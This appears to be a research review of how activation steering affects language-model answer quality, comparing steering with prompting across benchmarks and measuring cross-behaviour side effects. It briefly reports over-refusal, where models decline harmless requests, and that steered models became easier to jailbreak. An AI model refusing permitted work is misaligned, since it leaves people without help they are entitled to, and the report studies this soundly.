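# Side Effects of Activation Steering on Answer Quality, Alone and in Combination

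## Activation steering and the meanings of answer quality

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing its internal state while it generates text, without changing the weights it learned in training. Researchers have used it to make models more or less flattering, concise, formal, humorous or ready to refuse a request. It is appealing mostly because it takes a few hundred example texts and no retraining, but the edit may also change things it wasn't meant to. For example, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) tested steering on models that training had made more sycophantic or more prone to invent facts. Steering against the unwanted trait reduced it, but could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

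Determining how much steering worsens a model's answers is harder than it seems, because answers can get worse in several ways and some traits make an answer less useful whatever their cause.

### From activations to a steering vector

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, has 80 layers. The numbers at each stage are the model's activations. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list at any depth is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream, and steering research now uses their terms.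 The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

Because each layer adds its output to the state it receives, an experimenter can also add a vector to that state, and the remaining layers will process the result like any other state. If some direction in this space is associated with flattery, adding a vector in that direction should give the later layers a state similar to the one they would receive in the middle of a flattering answer.

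*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the difference of means as the most widely used method for finding the direction. Researchers run texts that show the trait and texts that don't through the model, and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average activation for the texts with the trait minus the average for the texts without it.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did this for 36 writing styles. They wrote one set of prompts that told the model to use a style, such as a formal tone, and another that told it to avoid the style. They paired these prompts with questions on unrelated everyday subjects to keep the subject matter out of the vector. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) discarded responses that didn't follow the style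 instruction, and the researchers averaged the activations over every token of the remaining responses. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used more closely matched pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, and the researchers compared the activations at that letter.

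The pairs are matched carefully because any consistent difference between the two sets remains after the subtraction. If a model's formal answers also tend to be longer than its informal ones, the "formal" vector will partly represent length too.

At generation time the intervention is a single addition at the chosen layer:

**h′ = h + αv**

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α (alpha) is the steering strength. A negative α steers away from the trait. Panickssery and colleagues give an example of both signs in which a user proposes eating dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, the model called it a great idea at α = 2, but at α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet and warned about sugar and fat. They apply the vector at every token position after the prompt, so steering affects the whole answer.

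A two-dimensional toy example shows what α does and doesn't determine. Suppose the activations average (1, 5) over formal texts and (1, 3) over the others. Then v = (0, 2), which has length 2. We can compare v with a longer vector in the same direction, using an activation h = (3, 4), which has length 5.

| α | v | Shift αv | Length of shift | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | (3, 6) |
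| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 6) | 6 | (3, 10) |
| 1 | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | 6 | (3, 10) |

The length of the shift is the size of α times the length of v, so tripling either one has the same effect. The shift's effect on the model also depends on the length of h. A shift of length 6 would greatly change an activation of length 5 but barely change one of length 500.

This is why α alone is a poor measure of how strongly a model was steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each vector at the length the data produced. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, shrink every vector to length 1 and then multiply it by a factor that evens out magnitudes across layers. An α of 2 can therefore be weak steering under one convention and strong steering under the other. Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, so researchers usually tune α for each vector. Subbiah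 and colleagues chose the layer and strength that produced the most of the trait while keeping average coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

### Other ways to edit activations

Adding a fixed vector has the known weakness that it applies the same push whether or not the model was already showing the trait, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. Several alternatives handle this differently.

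Directional ablation, which *SteeringSafety* (2025) lists alongside vector addition, deletes the component of h along v. Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), keeps that component from falling below a floor τ. The formula is h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where v has length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v. With τ = 4, a component of 3 rises to 4, and a component of 6 doesn't change. *The Assistant Axis* uses capping to keep models near their default assistant manner, and sets τ at the 25th percentile of the values recorded over a large collection of responses.

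Other methods still add a vector but change how the vector or its strength is obtained. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and steering a feature means using its direction as v. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compute a separate strength for each token from the activations. They had noticed that a prompt asking for a trait changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token.

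### Five properties that go by the name of quality

Studies of steering use "quality" for at least five properties of an answer.

Coherence is whether the text is fluent, consistent and free of repetition or nonsense. It is a property of the text and its immediate context, so a well-written paragraph about tulips is coherent even if the user asked about tax. Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. Papers define relevance differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores it from 0 (unrelated) to 2 (clearly and directly related). *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) also lowers the relevance score for hallucinations, so its score partly reflects factual accuracy, unlike Yang and colleagues'.

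Task accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that the model gets right. Typical tests are MMLU and the mathematics benchmark MATH. Instruction following is whether the answer obeys explicit demands, such as a word limit or a required format. The usual test is IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. Perceived helpfulness is how useful a reader judges the answer to be, and a reader who doesn't know the right answer has to judge it largely by how it looks.

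Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc, and wants the answer in one sentence. A model steered toward warmth replies:

> What a lovely thing to wonder about! Air pressure drops as you climb, so water boils at a lower temperature up there. At the top it's about 70 °C, so give your pasta a few extra minutes and enjoy the view.

The reply is coherent and on topic, but its figure of 70 is wrong (the true figure is about 84 °C), and it ignores the request for one sentence. Many readers would still find it helpful, because the explanation is correct and friendly and 70 looks plausible.

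An evaluator who scored only coherence and relevance would give the Mont Blanc reply full marks. The reply would plausibly also get the maximum composite score, which Yang and colleagues use to pick each method's steering strength. This score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, which cover relevance, fluency and how clearly the trait shows. They test accuracy and instruction following separately. A claim that steering preserved answer quality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of quality.

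### The cost of the trait and the damage from the method

Suppose someone steers the same model toward curtness and it replies "About 84 °C." The reply is coherent, relevant, correct and as short as the user wanted, but a reader may still rate it below an unsteered answer that explained the role of air pressure.

The experimenter wanted a curt answer and got one, so it would be odd to say that steering broke anything, even though readers tend to find curt answers less helpful. This report calls that loss of helpfulness the trait loss, because it comes with the trait however the model acquired it. Damage is any further loss that the method causes, such as a wrong number, a drift off the subject or a garbled sentence, none of which curtness requires. The MMLU losses that Anthropic reports look more like damage, because a model can become less sycophantic without getting more knowledge questions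 wrong. Trait loss and damage don't match up neatly with the five senses of quality, however. A model that becomes curt by skipping its working may make more arithmetic mistakes whether a vector or a prompt made it curt, and those mistakes would be trait loss.

Adopting a trait can greatly reduce answer quality, even without steering. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked three language models to "be concise" in the system prompt, then had a model judge compare each answer with a neutral one from the same model. If the request had made no difference, the concise answers would have won about half the comparisons. They won 23.2% for helpfulness and 25.6% for expertise. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because no human readers judged the answers, but none of it can be steering damage because no activations were edited.

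Ong and colleagues introduce the side effects of activation steering with the example that making a model more concise can make it seem less expert. They cite Cho and colleagues, who used a prompt, not steering, to get concise answers. The example is therefore a fair illustration of traits that change together, but it isn't evidence that steering does harm.

Cho and colleagues' figures also show that the penalty depends on which trait the answers have, not on length alone. Asking for "efficient" answers shortened them markedly too, but those answers won 33.8% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 37.8% on expertise.

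A comparison between steered answers and the unsteered baseline, meaning the same model on the same prompts with no intervention, lumps trait cost and damage together. To separate them an evaluator needs a trait-matched comparison, with answers that show the same trait to the same degree but got it another way, usually from a prompt. If Q stands for any quality score, the total loss splits like this:

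**Q(unsteered) − Q(steered) = [Q(unsteered) − Q(matched)] + [Q(matched) − Q(steered)]**

The first bracket estimates the quality lost to the trait itself, and the second estimates the damage from steering. Suppose readers give the unsteered answers 80 out of 100, the steered curt answers 62, and equally curt prompted answers 65. Steering lowers the score by 18 points in total, of which 15 come from curtness and 3 from the steering method. Without the prompted answers, an evaluator would attribute all 18 points to the method. Someone deciding whether to deploy a curt assistant should consider the full 18-point loss, since users will experience all of it. If they have already decided on curtness and are choosing between a vector and a prompt, only the 3-point difference is relevant.

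The steered and prompted answers have to show the same trait to the same degree. If the steered answers are much curter, some of the quality loss that comes from curtness itself will be counted as damage from steering. Yang and colleagues deal with this by plotting side effects against how strongly the trait shows, so that readers can compare methods at the same level. One pair of results, on the small model Gemma-2-2B, comes close to a match. Relative to the unsteered model, a well-written prompt raised trait expression by 0.96 on the 0–2 scale, and RePS, a method that learns its intervention from preference data, raised it by 0.92. Relevance fell by 0.11 with the prompt and by 0.48 with RePS. On this reading, the additional drop of 0.37 under RePS is damage. That figure is rough, because the results are averages over 50 traits and trait expression was matched only in the aggregate.

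Prompts can also do harm, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the same experiment a cruder prompt, a fixed template with the trait's name filled in, produced less of the trait than the well-written one (0.77) and reduced relevance more (0.30). Had Yang and colleagues used only the template, they would have attributed more of the lost relevance to the trait itself and less to steering. It is therefore sensible to compare steering with the best alternative anyone can find at the same level of the trait, and even then "damage" means damage beyond what that alternative does. Heyman and Vandeputte instead hold quality roughly fixed by looking at highly coherent answers, and ask how much of the trait each method produces.

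Comparing steered and prompted answers can be informative even when their trait levels differ, as long as it is clear which answers show more of the trait. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting across 50 behaviours. Relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3 against about 88. The trait levels were not equal. When the target was a public figure such as Marie Curie, steered answers scored 51.4 for the trait and prompted answers from the same model scored 89.1. But answers that show less of a trait should, if anything, lose less quality because of it, so the trait itself is a poor explanation for gaps this wide. Excessive steering strength is a more likely explanation. Bas and Novak tried values of α from 1 to 20, and coherence fell close to zero at the upper end. If their averages include those settings,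 they partly describe steering at strengths that nobody would choose.

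## Benchmark tests of accuracy, coherence and relevance under one intervention

The harm a single steering intervention does to answer quality varies widely across published tests. In one test, steering an 8-billion-parameter model toward certain traits lowered its MMLU accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. In another, most methods lowered accuracy on the same benchmark by about a point. The tests targeted different traits, used different methods and steered at very different strengths. They also scored the answers in ways that detect different kinds of damage.

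### Feature steering on exam questions

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that turns a plain request such as "be funny" into edits to sparse-autoencoder features. The tool generates texts with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and calculates a target value for each feature. They used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B toward 14 traits, including humorous, concise and authoritative. Each model answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. A model judge rated coherence and the target behaviour from 1 to 5.

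| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompted | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B | Unsteered | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompted | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer lowered the small model's accuracy by 17.8 points and the large model's by 12.1, relative to the unsteered baseline. The drops in the paper's headline figures are slightly larger, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, because they are measured from the prompted model.

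Accuracy rose by a point or two when the prompt asked for the trait, but the prompts didn't change the answers much. On the 70B model they raised the average behaviour score by 0.02, against 0.48 for Auto Steer, so this is far from a trait-matched comparison. Scores for some traits also had little room to rise. Answers to exam questions are already professional in tone, and the judge gave both models about 4.9 out of 5 for that trait before the prompt asked for it.

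The results for individual traits are better evidence that the method itself caused the harm. When Auto Steer made the 8B model "educational and accessible", accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what a model would get by guessing among four options, even though an accessible explanation can still be correct. Accuracy fell to 32.2% for humorous answers and 33.3% for emotional ones, and coherence was below 2 for all three traits. Steering toward concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers left accuracy at about 61%. The 70B model was generally less affected, but steering it to be motivational still lowered its accuracy to 36.3%.

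Some of this lost accuracy reflects missing answers. Sprejer and colleagues required the model to tag its final choice and counted untagged responses, which tended to be incoherent, as wrong. Coherence and correctness correlated at about r = 0.3 in both models. Responses rated near 1 for coherence were right 30–35% of the time, and those rated 5 were right 70–90% of the time. They conclude that steering disrupts the reasoning itself as well as the wording. That may be true, but garbled text that never reaches an answer would produce the same correlation, as would hard questions on which the model both rambles and answers wrongly.

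They also tested only the strength that Goodfire recommends. That is reasonable for finding out what a customer would get by default, but a weaker setting might have produced most of the behaviour with much less loss of answer quality.

### Comparing methods along a curve

Yang and colleagues examine steering strength with SteerScope, an evaluation suite that covers 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods include difference-of-means vectors, directions from sparse autoencoders, trained interventions, and networks that generate a vector from a written description. Prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning serve as baselines.

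SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the target appears in the answer, eleven measure side effects, and three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. Six of the side-effect metrics concern answer quality in the senses used here: relevance, fluency, MMLU, MATH, IFEval and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The other five concern truthfulness, social bias, jailbreaks and needless refusals.

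Most methods have a strength setting, and comparing methods at one setting each can mislead. On the 9B model, at the strengths Yang and colleagues selected, difference-of-means steering lowered relevance by 0.38 on the 0–2 scale and raised the trait score by 0.46. HyperSteer, which generates its vectors with a separate network, lowered relevance slightly more, by 0.44, but raised the trait score by 1.25. Methods can't be compared at the same numerical strength either, since the strengths tested ran from 0.2 to 5 for most methods but from 10 to 1,100 for one of them on the 2B model. Yang and colleagues therefore run each adjustable method at many strengths and plot side effects against trait expression.

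To get one number for the side effects, they take the drop on each metric as a share of that metric's full range, d, and average the eleven results:

**Composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11**

Suppose relevance falls by 0.4 on its two-point scale, MMLU accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, and nothing else changes. These drops are 0.20 and 0.10 as shares of their full scales, and dividing their sum by 11 gives a composite of about 0.03. The composite can therefore be small even when users would notice the loss.

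No activation steering method produced more of the trait than the well-written prompt on either model without also causing a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which applies Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token strengths at every layer, came closest to outperforming the prompt. At the strength with the best harmonic-mean score, it raised trait expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that learn their intervention through training generally did better than those that extract a direction from the activations. For most methods, side effects increased with trait expression.

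Equal weights for the eleven metrics are arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, some other method beat the well-written prompt on both trait expression and composite side effects in fewer than 0.2% of draws on either model. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, this rose to 11.4% on the 2B model and 7.9% on the 9B model. So some methods beat the prompt on particular metrics, and someone who cares about a single capability is better served by that metric alone than by the composite.

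The result also doesn't show that prompting is better than steering in general. The prompt has no strength setting, so it occupies a single point on the graph. A method that produces more of the trait but lowers answer quality further is not necessarily worse than the prompt, because whether the extra trait justifies the lower quality depends on the use.

### Relevance and fluency in English and four other languages

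Yang and colleagues also measured relevance and fluency separately for 50 text concepts, first with English prompts and then with matching prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each entry below gives the 9B model's English result, then its average for the other four languages. All three measures run from 0 to 2, and changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language. A negative loss is an improvement.

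| Method | Trait gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written prompt | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Template prompt | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | −0.03 / −0.12 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| RePS | 1.39 / 1.34 | 0.66 / 0.89 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 / 1.24 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
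| Difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |

The difference-of-means vector produced less than half as much of the trait as the well-written prompt and reduced relevance about ten times as much.

Three of the methods reached nearly the same trait level in English, between 1.39 and 1.45, so their side effects can be compared at a roughly equal trait level. Relevance fell by 0.20 with A-PSR, 0.51 with the template prompt and 0.66 with RePS. At this level, A-PSR steering kept answers on topic better than the crude template prompt did, although its text was slightly less fluent. Yang and colleagues' result in favour of prompting depends on the better prompt, which another language model wrote for each concept.

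Some loss of relevance is also built into the task. The targets are 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, and steering succeeds when the concept appears in the answer. The instructions for writing the training examples ask for a response related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", and the instructions behind both prompts also allow the concept to appear where it doesn't fit. An answer about tax that has to mention a bridge will lose some relevance whichever steering method is used. The well-written prompt's loss of 0.04 suggests that this unavoidable loss is small, at least up to a trait gain of about 1.1. But the benchmark provides better evidence about inserting subject matter than about changing tone or manner.

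The judged scores also omit much of the damage A-PSR does to answer quality. Its composite of 0.12 means its losses on the eleven metrics total about 1.3. Relevance and fluency, once divided by their two-point range, account for only about 0.15 of that, so the other nine metrics must have worsened by about 13 percentage points on average. This estimate is rough, because the relevance and fluency figures come from the 50 text concepts and the composite covers a wider set. Still, it suggests the judge scored A-PSR's answers higher than the benchmark results would warrant. The judge was also given at most 128 tokens of each answer, so its scores would not reflect any later deterioration.

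In the other four languages, the steered models mostly kept the trait but lost more relevance and fluency than in English. On the 2B model, difference-of-means steering raised the trait by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but its relevance loss grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others, and its fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance losses grew for 11 of the 13 methods in the main 2B comparison, and fluency losses for 9. The well-written prompt was only slightly affected. Its relevance loss on the 2B model rose from 0.11 to 0.20, and its fluency loss hardly changed.

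Weaker Korean or Italian skills in Gemma can't by themselves explain these figures, because the comparison is with the unsteered model in the same language. The steering strengths were tuned on English prompts and evidently don't carry over. An evaluator who checked only whether the trait still appeared in Korean and Italian would have missed the damage to answer quality.

### Averages that include extreme strengths

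Bas and Novak also found that steering produced much less coherent answers than prompting, with scores of 49.3 and about 88 out of 100, respectively. Excessive steering strength may explain much of the gap, because they report the averages as covering all trials and don't specify which strength they used for the comparison.

As the steering strength α increased on Llama 3.1 8B, trait expression rose to a peak at low or moderate values and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

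In the sweep, trait scores peaked lower for personality traits than for persona archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates. In the comparison with prompting, however, steered personality traits scored higher, averaging 90.8 against 67.1 for archetypes. The two results probably come from different settings, which makes it even harder to tell what the coherence average describes.

Other signs suggest that this study did not use the best steering available. Bas and Novak built each vector from only five pairs of contrasting prompts, combined with 20 questions. In their test on one persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed. They also steered every behaviour at layer 15, though they acknowledge that some might respond better at another layer.

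Despite these problems, the difference between kinds of behaviour holds. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on undesirable behaviours such as sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse on archetypes and public figures. Bas and Novak argue that this is because a vector can shift a disposition the model already has, but can't supply the facts needed to sound like Marie Curie.

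### Tests that found little loss

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reached a much milder conclusion. They steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it looks dangerous. They also steered the models to rely on text supplied with a question when it contradicts what the models learned in training.

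They compared five methods and tested general abilities with MMLU, the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a fluency score based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. The table gives the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, when they steered against over-refusal while including examples meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

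| Method | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −7 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| Linear probe | 0 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Supervised steering vector | −8 | −29 | −8 | 0 |
| ReFT-r1 | +3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | −1 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The average change is a loss of just over one point if we exclude the supervised steering vector, which is trained directly to make the desired responses more likely. That vector lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and its GSM8K accuracy from 19% to 2%. These drops seem to be due more to the particular vector than to the method, because when Goyal and Daumé left out the examples of harmful requests and refusals, the same method lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by only 3 points.

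Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserves general abilities, and their results mostly support this for four of the five methods. Their evidence is that the losses were not statistically significant, which is weaker than showing quality preservation, meaning that quality fell by no more than a margin stated in advance. For example, the losses they treat as insignificant include a 7-point drop on MMLU for Llama 8B under difference-of-means steering, which many users would consider too much. The GSM8K results for Gemma 2B cannot show whether steering did damage, because the unsteered model already scored zero, mostly by not following the required answer format.

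Steering could also make text less fluent with little change in accuracy. When Goyal and Daumé steered Qwen toward the supplied text with ReFT-r1, its MMLU score rose by one point and its GSM8K score fell by three, but perplexity rose from about 4 to about 15. Testing on the two benchmarks alone would not have shown this loss of fluency.

Their main warning concerns safety: steered models that behaved well on ordinary tests became easier to manipulate with jailbreaks or misleading text.

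*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also describes performance on MMLU and on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA as "virtually unchanged" under steering. The changes are typically below 5%, but the largest are 8.5 points from a baseline of 59.6% and 12.3 points from a baseline of 46.1%. The description is fair for most combinations of model and benchmark but not for those two, and a reader who plans to deploy a particular vector on a particular model needs the worst cases as much as the typical ones.

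### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how strongly the studies steered. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones on a validation set, which rules out settings that push every answer in the same direction. They steered at only one layer and one token position because they expected this to disturb other abilities less than steering everywhere. They also sought a fairly small change. The unsteered Llama 8B already complied with 84% of the harmless requests in their main test, and steering with a difference of means raised this by 8 points. Sprejer and colleagues made a much larger change, turning exam answers into jokes, and used a default strength not tuned for those questions.

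Answer quality can also drop abruptly as steering strength increases. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fluency stayed largely intact at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6, where steering worked best, but deteriorated markedly at 0.8 and above. These values don't apply to other vectors, but they show how two teams could test the same method at nearby strengths and form opposite impressions of it.

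How researchers score a benchmark matters almost as much. In Sprejer and colleagues' test, the model wrote out its reasoning under steering, so an early mistake or stretch of nonsense became context for the rest of the answer. Yang and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the candidate answers, so the model wrote nothing and errors couldn't accumulate. Steering can therefore look much safer in one study than in another, even on the same benchmark. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of steering in models stored at reduced numerical precision, calls MMLU "dose-blind", apparently because the score is a poor indicator of how strongly a model was steered. It uses GSM8K as its main test of capability because the model has to generate a solution.

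Steering does sometimes lower MMLU scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, using each to steer toward honesty and toward compassion. One of them, StMP, stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered MMLU score for both traits. Another, StTP, largely preserved capabilities when steering toward compassion but lost 16 points on MMLU when steering toward honesty. The paper's explanation is that the activations of neutral tokens fall on the dishonest side of the boundary StTP uses, so the method corrects those tokens too. Since the model and method were the same for both traits, the difference came from how each trait's direction relates to ordinary text.

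A trait can also conflict directly with the task. *Abstract Activation Spaces* steers models to judge arguments by their logical form and ignore whether the conclusion is believable. It measures accuracy with a penalty for being swayed by belief. On English problems, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 95.0 with steering and 81.7 when prompted to reason step by step. But performance on factual questions fell sharply as steering suppressed the meaning of the text, while performance on formal logic often held up better. We should expect a model that ignores what words refer to to get worse at recalling facts. The decline comes mostly from the trait itself, so a gentler method wouldn't prevent it unless it also restricted the trait to problems where it helps.

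The choice of method explains some of the remaining gap. Goyal and Daumé left sparse autoencoders out of their study because earlier work had found them less effective and sometimes harmful to capabilities. Yang and colleagues' results give that decision some support. On the 9B model, steering a single sparse-autoencoder feature raised the trait by only 0.20 and lowered relevance by 0.30. Auto Steer, the tool behind Sprejer and colleagues' severe losses, is also built on sparse autoencoders. It edits several features at once and optimises their values, so Yang and colleagues' result doesn't test it directly, but it makes the losses less surprising.

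Model size may matter too, but the evidence is limited. Sprejer and colleagues found smaller losses at 70B than at 8B, but the default strength may have been milder for the larger model. They also describe a 2024 case study in which Durmus and colleagues steered features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, to reduce social bias. Steering had unpredictable effects on other behaviours and reduced coherence at extreme values. So steering can degrade a production model too, although the case study doesn't show how much quality it would lose at a moderate strength.

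An evaluator might test many strengths and keep only those that leave a chosen set of benchmarks intact. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does roughly this with contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. It judges each change in benchmark performance by the lower end of its confidence interval, so a strength is less likely to pass when the measurement is uncertain. A usable range of strengths exists under this rule, and within it the vectors work much better than control vectors of the same length built from shuffled labels. But interventions that passed could still damage capabilities outside the chosen set, and their effects didn't always carry over to open-ended answers. Choosing the strength on some benchmarks and reporting the losses on others would give a less biased estimate of the damage from steering.

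## Unintended changes in style, reasoning and other behaviours

Steering can change an answer in unintended ways even when the answer remains fluent and correct. The answer may give fewer examples, sound less formal or no longer suggest next steps. Tests of accuracy and coherence mostly miss such changes, so several groups have measured them directly. They found that steering one behaviour usually changes many others, but they rarely established whether this made the answers worse.

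### Steering one behaviour and measuring 67

Ong and colleagues made the broadest of these measurements. They listed 67 assistant behaviours, such as giving examples, admitting uncertainty, writing unit tests and refusing risky requests. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward one behaviour at a time and recorded how all 67 changed. In the resulting table, which they call a cross-effect matrix, each row is a behaviour they steered and each column is a behaviour they measured.

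Each steering vector was a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts, and was kept only if it moved its own behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52 vectors on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector were still measured as possible side effects, because a model can become less cautious, for example, even if nobody has found a vector that controls caution.

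Next, they looked for the range of strengths at which they could apply each steering vector without the text breaking down. To count as within the range, the text could not become too repetitive, and its perplexity could rise by at most 20%. Nearly all the side effects they report therefore come from text that would pass a simple fluency check.

They picked five strengths in each range and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts covered ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They needed this variety because a behaviour can change only on prompts where it could appear. A model judge then scored every answer on every behaviour, almost always on a scale from 1 to 4.

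Each prompt now had 20 scores for each measured behaviour, and Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line through them:

**slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²**

Here, s is the judge's score and ᾱ is the average steering strength. The matrix entry is the average slope over all prompts. Multiplying it by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score, which makes vectors with different ranges easier to compare.

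Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for giving examples are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The slope is then 1.7/10, or 0.17. The strengths span a range of 4, so the total change from steering fully against the behaviour to steering fully toward it is 0.68 points. The change from the unsteered answer to either extreme is about half that.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. That is about 22 side effects per steered behaviour on Gemma-3-4B and about 33 on the other two models. The median significant effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range, but some were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, by 1.09 points. Steering toward minimal answers lowered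 the score for giving examples by 0.92 points.

As a control, Ong and colleagues steered in random directions, which changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular directions, not from steering in any direction. However, the control was small, using one random seed and covering only six entries of the matrix.

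### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. It ranges from answers that include unrequested suggestions, give examples and build up from the basics to answers that are punchy and minimal. Many vectors with unrelated names shift answers along this range, which is why a vector for explaining policy also produces more examples and more initiative.

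Ong and colleagues found the same dominant pattern after adjusting the scores for answer length, which suggests that it didn't arise simply because the judge gave longer answers higher marks. A model based on length alone explained at most 19% of the variation in the matrix. The pattern doesn't seem to come from overlapping definitions either. When they scored unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviours, the strongest shared pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance.

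Steering would still have many side effects even if answers kept the same level of elaboration. For roughly half of the significant pairs, most of the effect came from something other than changes in elaboration. On the Gemma models, this was also true of most of the effect on core safety behaviours such as refusing dangerous requests, so an evaluator can't assume that safety is unchanged because the level of detail is.

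### Why similar vectors can have opposite effects

Steering two behaviours can have opposite effects on each other. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer includes uncertainties, while an answer that focuses on uncertainties covers less of the subject. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The signs usually stayed the same when Ong and colleagues recalculated them on separate halves of the prompts.

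The cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, cannot fully predict how steering with one affects the behaviour targeted by the other. Researchers often compare vectors this way, and may conclude, for instance, that a new vector is unlikely to affect refusals because it has a low similarity to the refusal vector. But cosine similarity is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering. The effect of thoroughness steering on uncertainty has the opposite sign to the effect of uncertainty steering on thoroughness, so a single prediction based on their similarity must be wrong for one of them. The same is true of any symmetric measure.

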